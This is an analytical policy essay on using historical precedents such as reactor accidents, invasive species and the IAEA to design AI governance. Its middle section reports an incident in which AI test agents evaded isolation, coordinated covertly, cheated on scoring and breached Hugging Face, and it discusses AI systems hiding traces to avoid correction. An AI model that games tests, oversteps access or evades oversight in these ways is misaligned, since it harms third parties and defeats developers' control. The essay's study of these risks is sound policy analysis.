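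The theory is more helpful for setting goals. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if an employer rewards only the part of a job that is easy to measure, workers will neglect the rest. The boat-racing program shows the same problem in software. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), compare a flawed reward to a contract that fails to cover every situation. When people find a gap in a contract, they fill it with custom, common sense and what they expect a court would decide. An AI system may have learned a good deal about human customs from its training data and still not follow them.

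Invasive species are a precedent for a danger that acts for itself and has no owner. In 1935 Australian scientists released about 2,400 young cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to the beetles, poisoned many of the native animals that ate them, and now number in the hundreds of millions. Governments cannot deter an invasive species, so quarantine law is aimed at importers, much as AI law would have to be aimed at developers. Australia now assesses new plant species before anyone may import them.

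Eradication also works sometimes. Coypu, large South American rodents that had escaped from fur farms, were damaging riverbanks and crops in eastern England. In 1981 the government hired 24 trappers to eradicate them. Because the trappers would lose their jobs if they succeeded, the government offered them a bonus of up to three years' pay for finishing, and by 1989 the coypu were gone. Zoologists could calculate how many trappers the campaign needed because coypu breed at a known rate and kept walking into the same kind of trap. A capable AI system that escaped might learn to avoid a trap after seeing it once, and could copy itself far faster than any rodent breeds.

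## Whether AI incidents will prompt action as earlier disasters did

Australia began to screen imported plants long after the cane toad had shown how much damage a new species could do. Many plans for governing AI assume a similar sequence. Governments may refuse inspections or limits on training today, but advocates of these measures expect governments to accept them after a frightening failure. A warning event is a harmful or alarming incident that leads governments to act before something worse happens.

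### What Hiroshima changed

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb and negotiate international control of it. Neither took his advice. But by December 1945 the US State Department had a plan for international control, and Stalin had agreed to a United Nations commission on it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces how such ideas became official policy. The proposals were more radical than those for any other weapon of the 1940s, and would have placed heavier duties on states than the new United Nations charter did.

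Governments considered international control of nuclear weapons partly because two cities had been destroyed. Zaidi and Dafoe also point to the world war that had just ended, which left many people feeling that ordinary politics had failed. Governments were already building new international institutions, and the scientists who had made the bomb used their sudden fame to campaign for control. An AI disaster in an otherwise normal year might frighten people as much, but governments might be less willing to experiment.

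The opening lasted less than a year. In February and March 1946, Americans learned of a Soviet spy ring, Soviet troops missed a deadline to leave Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. By the time Bernard Baruch presented his plan in mid-1946, the American government had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. Some of the earlier support had been shallow. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, came to support cooperation after he found that having the bomb did not help him bargain with the Soviets.

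Hiroshima also led Stalin to speed up his own bomb project. An AI incident could likewise lead rivals to speed up their work, because evidence that a system is dangerous is also evidence that it is powerful. In the United States, the most durable result was a domestic law, signed in August 1946, that created a civilian atomic energy commission. It also stopped Americans from sharing nuclear secrets with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

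### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Reactor accidents are a closer comparison for AI because companies and governments were already running the technology when it failed. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped, and most later studies found no clear effect on health, but about 140,000 people left their homes.

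After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission reported within seven months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and demanded better training, clearer control rooms and workable evacuation plans. It could act quickly because Congress had given it these powers years earlier.

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 killed about 30 people within months and forced more than 100,000 to move that year. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted two treaties, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping after them, and the Soviet Union signed both. The International Atomic Energy Agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the previous two years, so diplomats could build on them.

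Governments agreed much less about nuclear power itself. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum, while France kept building new ones. Soviet experts at first mainly blamed the operators. In 1992, an international advisory group gave much more weight to the reactor's design.

The political scientist John Kingdon used the term "policy window" for a moment when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and favourable politics come together. The nuclear cases suggest, more specifically, that an event is more likely to produce policy if its cause is clear, its victims are visible, somebody has a proposal ready, and no easy alternative explanation lets everyone else carry on as before.

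| | Hiroshima | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes, within months | Disputed for years | Disputed |
| Visible victims | Tens of thousands of deaths | No proven deaths, but mass flight | About 30 early deaths and mass evacuation | One company and a few of its customers |
| Ready proposal | Outlines from 1944 | Yes, and a regulator to impose it | Guidelines from 1984–85 | Many, with little agreement |
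| Easy alternative explanation | None | Operator error | Western reactors are different | One company tested carelessly |

The Three Mile Island accident changed regulation even though no death was proven to have resulted from it, so not all of the conditions are necessary. An existing regulator seems to make action much easier after an alarming event, because it can act without first winning a legislative majority.

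### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment without internet access and with some of the usual safeguards removed. Some of the exercises were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

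According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were trying to get past a check that the company's version of the test did not include. Some agents saw what the others were doing and refused to take part. OpenAI uses the boat-racing program of 2016 to illustrate the underlying fault.

METR's investigation had limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove confidential information, though METR says it noted in the report any other removal that was important to the conclusions.

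The cause was less obvious than in a reactor meltdown. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, by OpenAI, acknowledges that the company at first treated the break-in mainly as a security problem. OpenAI only later concluded that misaligned behaviour had driven it. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*, quotes a security specialist, Cris Thomas, who objects to the idea that an AI went rogue. Thomas argues that people designed the experiment and decided to keep it running after the warning signs. Both accounts can be true, but they support different laws. If careless testing was the problem, a rule about isolating test systems might be enough. But if training produced the behaviour, the same model could cause trouble even in a better-protected setting.

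There were also few victims for the public to sympathise with. The intruders reached five customer datasets. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited. A similar attack on a hospital might have killed people.

### What companies and governments did next

OpenAI acted fastest, pausing part of the training of its newest models, holding back its largest planned run and extending its monitoring to more of its internal tests. In August it called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. The phrase is fair, but OpenAI also benefits from presenting the break-in as a sign of where the whole industry is heading. When California sued, a company spokesman said the state was singling out OpenAI over a problem every major laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered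 changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Other companies also drew a lesson that suited their interests. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, dozens of firms led by Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence, and many of them had urged the government not to ban models with public weights (Perrigo, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, 2026). Safety advocates worried that open models, thought to be three to six months behind, would soon be capable of the same attack.

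Members of Congress proposed several bills. Two days after the disclosure, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September two House members proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, 2026). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

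Senators from both parties were also negotiating a broader safety bill, but the talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). An election was weeks away, and the White House opposed regulation. In November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety and cited the break-in as a reason (Smalley, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, 2026). A caucus can draft bills and hold briefings, but it has no power over companies.

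The break-in may not have caused all of this activity. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse cites people close to the Senate talks who said the main motive was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon. Coxon had warned that the race to build self-improving AI might lead to human extinction.

California did more, mostly through existing laws and pending bills. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed one bill under which the state will designate independent organisations to assess frontier models, and another that sets up a register of AI auditors. Both had been before the legislature since early 2025, so the break-in may have helped them pass but did not prompt them. The first covers models that companies put on the market, but OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the break-in.

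*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's announcement of a 15-state coalition, incorrectly says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. Officials who remember the incident that way are likely to ask for pre-release checks, which would have missed it.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

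The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents and two defendants would come to $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But the court could count violations differently, and the state also wants the company to give up related profits and change its practices. A court order of that kind would be the closest equivalent yet to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's demands after Three Mile Island.

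The international response was weaker than after Chernobyl, when the Soviet Union, which was responsible for the accident, joined the binding treaties of 1986. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

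### Whether the incident changed people's minds

The best evidence on how ordinary people react to the break-in comes from Engagious, a firm that was looking for arguments in favour of regulation. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in which participants recorded their reactions to a script about AI as they heard it. Engagious ran separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July and again in August.

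The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August script, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the break-in. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

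The finding is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The summary doesn't report the number of participants or the size of the effect, or name the client. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the two rounds. It replaced an argument that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising, and it admitted that the risks sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have contributed to the result. The summary also dismisses the arguments in a rival, optimistic script as weak, but the fault may lie more with the script than with the optimists' case.

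Two other observations are more useful because they do not obviously help the campaign. Most participants had not heard of the break-in before they arrived, though many experts considered it historic. And in July, participants supported the proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. If that is typical, public disbelief is not the main obstacle to legislation, and a more frightening incident might make less difference than advocates expect.

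### Small failures and late ones

Optimists about warning events think institutions can learn from failures like this one while the damage is still small. OpenAI's changes offer some support for this view. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Engineers had improved the monitor using what they learned from the incident, but the estimate still suggests existing methods could have stopped the attack.

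A failure teaches little if the people who notice it cannot get anyone to act. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators made much the same mistake that operators at Three Mile Island would make 18 months later. The Davis-Besse reactor was at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors warned colleagues in writing that the result could be far worse at full power, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

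OpenAI had similar chances. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages for one another. On 5 July the company opened a security investigation, and its repairs happened to erase the agents' message board. But the people in charge did not understand what the board meant, and the agents had another one within days. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had told executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its tests properly. The executives replied that testing had to be quick so that models could be released on time.

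METR wants outsiders to investigate the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what investigators would need to do, including running the models involved, reading complete transcripts and interviewing staff. They could also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears, which would help determine whether training or careless testing contributed more.

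Pessimists doubt that there will be many more chances to act on a warning. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the break-in a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The agents left tens of thousands of messages where people could later read them. A more capable system trying to avoid correction would have good reason to leave no such record, and its first unmistakable failure might come when its developer could no longer switch it off.

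A simple model shows where the two sides differ. Suppose a fraction *c* of serious AI failures are beyond correction, and the public learns of a fraction *d* of the others. The average number of public warnings before the first uncorrectable failure is then:

*d*(1 − *c*) / *c*

If *c* is 2% and companies disclose every failure, outsiders will get 49 warnings on average. If companies disclose a third, roughly the share alleged in California's complaint, outsiders will get about 16. If *c* is 30% and companies disclose a third, the average falls below one, so the first failure outsiders hear about could easily be the one that nobody can fix.

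Optimists think *c* is low and will rise slowly enough for people to notice. Pessimists expect it to rise as models become more capable, perhaps within a year or two. Nobody has a good way to measure it. Governments have more control over *d*, because they can require companies to report failures during internal testing and can protect employees who report them. A regulator that already had the power to halt a test could also act on the first warning, without waiting for Congress to pass a bill.

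## Whether to use precedents at all, and how to test one

Three Mile Island is a reason to give a regulator emergency powers in advance, and the 1976 swine flu programme is a reason to use them cautiously. Someone who notices that history can support either side may well decide that people should argue about AI directly, without precedents.

### The case against analogies

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has worked on AI forecasting, argued in 2024 that people often offer a comparison to explain an idea and then treat it as evidence for the idea. For example, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, has compared training an AI system to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asked why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee example shows that a carefully raised creature could turn on the people who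 raised it. To show that AI is likely to do so, Cotra would need a reason to think AI is more like a chimpanzee than a dog, and the comparison doesn't provide one.

Barnett accepts that a past case can be evidence if it belongs to a reference class. But whoever cites it should have looked for all the relevant cases, including those that don't help their argument.

Barnett mostly criticises comparisons with animals and aliens, which have no policy record. Historical precedents are open to a similar complaint. A sceptic can class AI with electricity and the steam engine, while a pessimist can class it with the arrival of a more capable species, which has often gone badly for the less capable ones. Each then objects to the other's choice, and people in these debates call the exchange "reference class tennis".

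Some people avoid choosing among precedents by saying that AI is too different from anything earlier for the historical record to apply. That argument can be as convenient as picking the precedent that suits one's conclusion. If they dismiss every reassuring precedent because future systems will be vastly more powerful, then no historical evidence could count against the danger, and they can't consistently keep citing the alarming precedents.

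### Why people cannot avoid comparisons

Barnett prefers detailed arguments about how AI systems work. He also described the future he expects, in which AI systems are "born directly into our society" and fill roles shaped for people. A reader objected that this makes them sound like children, most of whom grow up harmless. Barnett replied that he meant the passage as a picture, not an argument. That is fair, but he also considered it a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, and people trust extrapolations largely because similar trends have continued before.

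Detailed models of AI are even less help in designing institutions. Nobody can work out from the structure of a neural network how often governments turn inspectors away, or whether companies report their own mistakes. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) quotes the historian Robert Crowcroft, who calls the past "our sole repository for information about what works and what does not". This is slightly exaggerated, since governments can also run trials and exercises, but no exercise can show how a rival government will behave over twenty years.

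Officials will keep using precedents. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* (2025) quotes Ashton Carter, a former US defense secretary, who called historical reasoning "the dominant mental methodology of real policymakers". It also points out that anyone who says conceding Ukrainian territory to Russia would be another Munich is claiming that the differences don't matter, including the fact that Nazi Germany had no nuclear weapons. Others can challenge that claim once someone states it. If a government banned analogies from its memoranda, officials would still have them in mind, but nobody could check them.

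This seems a good answer to anyone who wants to give up precedents altogether, but it does not meet Barnett's demand for more rigour, which his critics largely share. It also leaves open what a rigorous comparison would involve.

### Neustadt and May's procedures

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives a simple example of an argument that needs checking: governments should regulate AI because it might do more harm than good, like cigarettes, which they already regulate. But governments control smoking mainly through taxes, age limits and advertising bans, which work because the harm comes from each person's own habit. These measures would do little about a misaligned system.

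Richard Neustadt, who co-wrote the study of the swine flu programme, and Ernest May, the historian who found that analogies usually misled officials, set out a way of making such checks in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They wanted something that busy people could do with a pencil. Drawing on Donato's account and the NASA history office's outline, the main steps are:

1. Write down what is known about the present situation, what is unclear and what people are merely presuming.
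2. For each precedent that someone raises, list its likenesses to the present and its differences. May's advice was to keep talking until there were at least three of each.
3. Ask "What is the story?" before asking "What is the problem?", and draw a timeline that goes back to the beginning.
4. State the odds of each outcome, as if placing a bet.
5. Ask what new evidence would change a presumption. Neustadt and May named this "Alexander's question" after Russell Alexander, who had put it to his colleagues in 1976.

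These steps are for people who want to copy a policy, since borrowing a concept, as Hatz argues, requires much less likeness.

Donato expects the lists alone to weed out many false analogies, but the record is less encouraging. McGeorge Bundy made a careful comparison of this kind in his 1965 memorandum on France and Vietnam, and he reached the wrong conclusion because he gave weight to differences that later disappeared. Donato's main success story is the Cuban missile crisis, in which Kennedy's advisers considered and dropped comparisons with Suez and the Berlin blockade. But they did this 24 years before Neustadt and May published their method. A list of differences also needs a column for whether each one affects the reason the earlier policy worked.

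Alexander's question may be the most useful step, because it makes people plan for being wrong. In *Reflections*, a chapter of the swine flu study, Neustadt and Fineberg extend it by asking which evidence would make us change course, and to what. They think officials could have announced that injections would start only after a second outbreak of a given size. Leading sceptics in the states told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and carried out vaccinations within two months if the virus had come back.

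### Testing an "IAEA for AI"

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives one of the more detailed versions of this proposal. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor whether countries followed them, and help more countries benefit from AI. Countries that did not follow the standards would lose access to the most advanced chips. Auditors might send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that answered late could be busy with an undeclared training run.

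The IAEA gained its powers more slowly than people who cite it tend to remember. Governments founded the agency in 1957, and its first inspection rules applied only to research reactors and small power reactors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The agency did not adopt its model agreement for finding undeclared nuclear work until 1997, and countries can still decline to sign an agreement based on it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a plan for the United States and China to set up an initial AI agency by 2028. If that agency developed at the IAEA's pace, it would get comparable powers in the late 2060s.

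AI resembles nuclear technology in at least three ways that bear on why nuclear inspection works. The largest training runs need enormous sites, and Belfield expects a single one to use 5 gigawatts by 2030, about as much as a city of a million people. In both fields, few companies supply the equipment. Each export-controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Countries would also have a similar reason to join an inspection system, since it would give them access to the technology and some assurance that others were not cheating.

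The most important difference is that inspectors can establish less about an AI model than about a nuclear program. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium, whereas a test of an AI model can reveal an ability but cannot prove that the model lacks one. Judging whether an AI system is hiding an ability may also require someone about as capable as the system, a difficulty that doesn't arise in inspecting uranium.

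Another difference is speed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave on 90 days' notice, as North Korea did in 2003. A large training run takes about that long, so a country that already had the chips could leave an AI treaty and have a new model almost at once. Private companies build AI, but this difference matters less here because the IAEA already inspects company-owned plants.

Belfield argues that training still needs buildings, power and chips, in response to critics who say software is too intangible to inspect. These physical requirements would help inspectors find a training run, but not judge the model it produced.

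According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the IAEA asks separately whether a country's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Iraq's declarations before 1991 were correct but badly incomplete. With AI, completeness might be easier to check than correctness as long as training needs huge sites that satellites can see. Checking correctness would be manageable if companies declared how much computing they had used, but very hard if they declared that a model was safe.

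Sorting the facts as Neustadt and May suggest gives something like this:

| | Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the work | The largest training runs now use huge data centres | Whether developers could spread a run over many small sites | They will not |
| Judging the model | Tests cannot prove that an ability is absent | How much computing makes a model dangerous | More computing means more danger |
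| Joining | Countries would have to consent | Whether the United States and China would | Access to chips is enough of a reward |
| Enforcement | The agency could not punish anyone itself | What governments would do about a violation | Somebody would act in time |

The right-hand column contains most of the argument for the agency. If, for illustration, each of the four presumptions independently has a 70% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. An agency could still be worth having if one of them were false, but people who find each presumption plausible may be surprised by how unlikely it is that all four are true.

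Some of the evidence has already changed. Belfield expected the agency to grow out of a network of government AI safety institutes that would test models together, but Rost reports that the United States has since withdrawn from its joint testing commitments. On enforcement, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that an AI agency, like the IAEA, would depend on its members' consent. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach in June 2025, years after the violations.

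Belfield partly answers Alexander's question by saying what would undermine the proposal: larger training runs no longer bringing gains, much more efficient methods, or training that developers can spread across many sites. But Belfield does not say what governments should do then. If a company trained a leading model across dozens of ordinary data centres, governments might have to rely on controls built into the chips instead of inspecting sites. If trial inspections could not match declared runs to the number of chips, governments might settle for an agreement to report incidents. If China or the United States refused to join, the other governments might use the agency only to limit the technology's spread.

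After these tests, the nuclear precedent still gives reasonable support for an agency that counts chips and looks for undeclared training runs. Many people worried about misaligned AI would also want the agency to certify models as safe, but the precedent gives very little support for that.

### A worked decision

An inspector who finds an undeclared training run also needs a rule that the run broke. Belfield describes two rules that governments could adopt at home: permission before a large training run starts, and approval before a model's public release. The following example shows how to choose between them. The numbers are illustrative, and each cost combines the harm the rule fails to prevent with the burden it imposes.

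| | Danger comes with public use, as with medicines | Danger arises during development |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before public release | 10 | 80 |
| Permission before training | 30 | 25 |

If AI is like medicines, approval before release imposes little burden and catches most problems. Requiring permission before training is more burdensome, because it delays harmless projects and reviewers have only a plan to examine. If the danger arises during development, approval before release comes too late, and most of the 80 is harm it fails to prevent.

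Let *p* be the probability that the danger arises during development. The expected costs are:

- approval before release: 10(1 − *p*) + 80*p* = 10 + 70*p*
- permission before training: 30(1 − *p*) + 25*p* = 30 − 5*p*

They are equal when 75*p* = 20, so *p* is about 0.27. Approval before release is the better choice if *p* is lower than that, and permission before training is better if it is higher. People who disagree about the probability can still agree on the policy, as long as their estimates are on the same side of 0.27.

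The break-even probability is well below a half because one mistake causes a larger loss than the other. Requiring permission before training when AI is really like medicines causes an unnecessary loss of 20. Relying on approval before release when the danger arises earlier adds a loss of 55. The break-even probability is therefore 20/(20 + 55), or about 0.27.

Now suppose an official lists ten features of medicines and finds that AI shares nine of them. Companies make both, millions of people use them, side effects vary from person to person, and so on. The official is unsure only about the tenth, whether the danger comes with public use. If the chance that the danger arises during development is 50%, approval before release, as for medicines, has an expected loss of 45, and permission before training has one of 27.5. Permission before training is therefore the better choice, despite the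 nine similarities. They would matter only if they changed one of the four losses.

The probability *p* may also differ between dangers. It is probably low for misuse, because criminals mostly need access to a model. It is probably higher for misaligned AI, since Anthropic judged that its internal use of its models was more likely to cause a catastrophe than its customers' use. An official could therefore sensibly favour different rules for misuse and misalignment.

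The example also shows the value of learning where the danger arises before choosing a rule. An official who knew this would face a cost of 10 in one case and 25 in the other, for an expected cost of 10 + 15*p*. At the break-even point, the information lowers the expected cost from about 29 under either rule to 14. At a probability of 5%, it saves less than 3. Research on this question is therefore most valuable to people who are close to undecided.

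The obvious objection is that the answer depends on invented costs. Replacing the 80 with 40 would raise the break-even point to 0.57, and replacing it with 800 would lower the break-even point to about 0.025. People who expect human extinction would use a much larger number, and then even a very small probability would justify almost any rule.

Reuel Stallones, a public-health dean on the vaccine committee, used the same kind of table to explain the 1976 swine flu decision to Neustadt and Fineberg. Its four boxes covered a pandemic or no pandemic, with or without a vaccination programme. He counted avoidable harm in only one box, a pandemic without a programme. If the other three involve no avoidable harm, the programme is the right choice at any probability of a pandemic above zero, so there is no need to estimate that probability. But the programme went ahead and no pandemic came, and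 that box contained the cases of paralysis.

Most of the committee's members seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these figures at the meeting. Many scientists thought it unprofessional to put a number on something they could not measure, and feared that the public would misunderstand it. Their concern about the public was reasonable, but experts should still compare estimates before a government vaccinates a whole country, because doing so can reveal a tenfold disagreement and make them explain it.

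### When combining precedents helps

Governments could also require permission before training and approval before release, combining the way reactors are regulated with the way medicines are. The Strategist recommends considering several analogies, because people who fixate on one tend to choose an overused one. Considering several is nearly always sensible, but combining them in one institution is riskier.

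Two precedents can strengthen an argument when the same mechanism worked in both. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) pairs nuclear inspection with the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit chemical plants and have overseen the destruction of declared stockpiles. Chemicals are cheaper and more widely used than uranium, so the convention is some evidence that inspection doesn't depend on a rare material. It is also a further warning about enforcement, since Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined.

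Precedents can also supply different parts of a system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a scheme with four bodies:

- a scientific panel like the one on climate change
- a monitoring organisation like the IAEA
- a fund to widen access, like the vaccine alliance Gavi
- a joint research project like CERN

The parts could help one another. For example, the scientific panel could advise the monitors on which training runs to look at. Nuclear governance already divides work in this way, with national regulators responsible for reactor safety and the IAEA checking what happens to the nuclear material. Rost rates this as the clearest allocation of authority among the six arrangements he compared.

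Combining features of different precedents in one agency causes problems when those features need opposite conditions to work. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results, while inspectors have to keep what they see confidential, or nobody would let them in. An agency that trained frontier models and inspected everyone else's would also be inspecting its competitors. Pilots report near misses to NASA because it cannot punish them, so an AI agency that copied both this scheme and a drug regulator's power to penalize would probably receive few voluntary reports.

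The United States Atomic Energy Commission was supposed to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. Critics said it neglected safety, and in 1974 Congress abolished it and gave reactor regulation to a separate commission. The IAEA still has a similar double task, mainly because countries accepted inspection in return for help with nuclear power.

Belfield wants an AI agency to have the same "dual mandate". Whether that would be coherent again depends on where the danger arises. If it comes mostly from misuse after release, the agency could share AI with countries that agreed to keep it from criminals. If it arises during training, helping more countries to train frontier models would spread the danger the agency was meant to contain. In that case, the agency would do better to offer access to finished models. The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan works in a similar way, holding reactor fuel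 for countries that cannot buy it elsewhere so that they have less reason to build their own enrichment plants.
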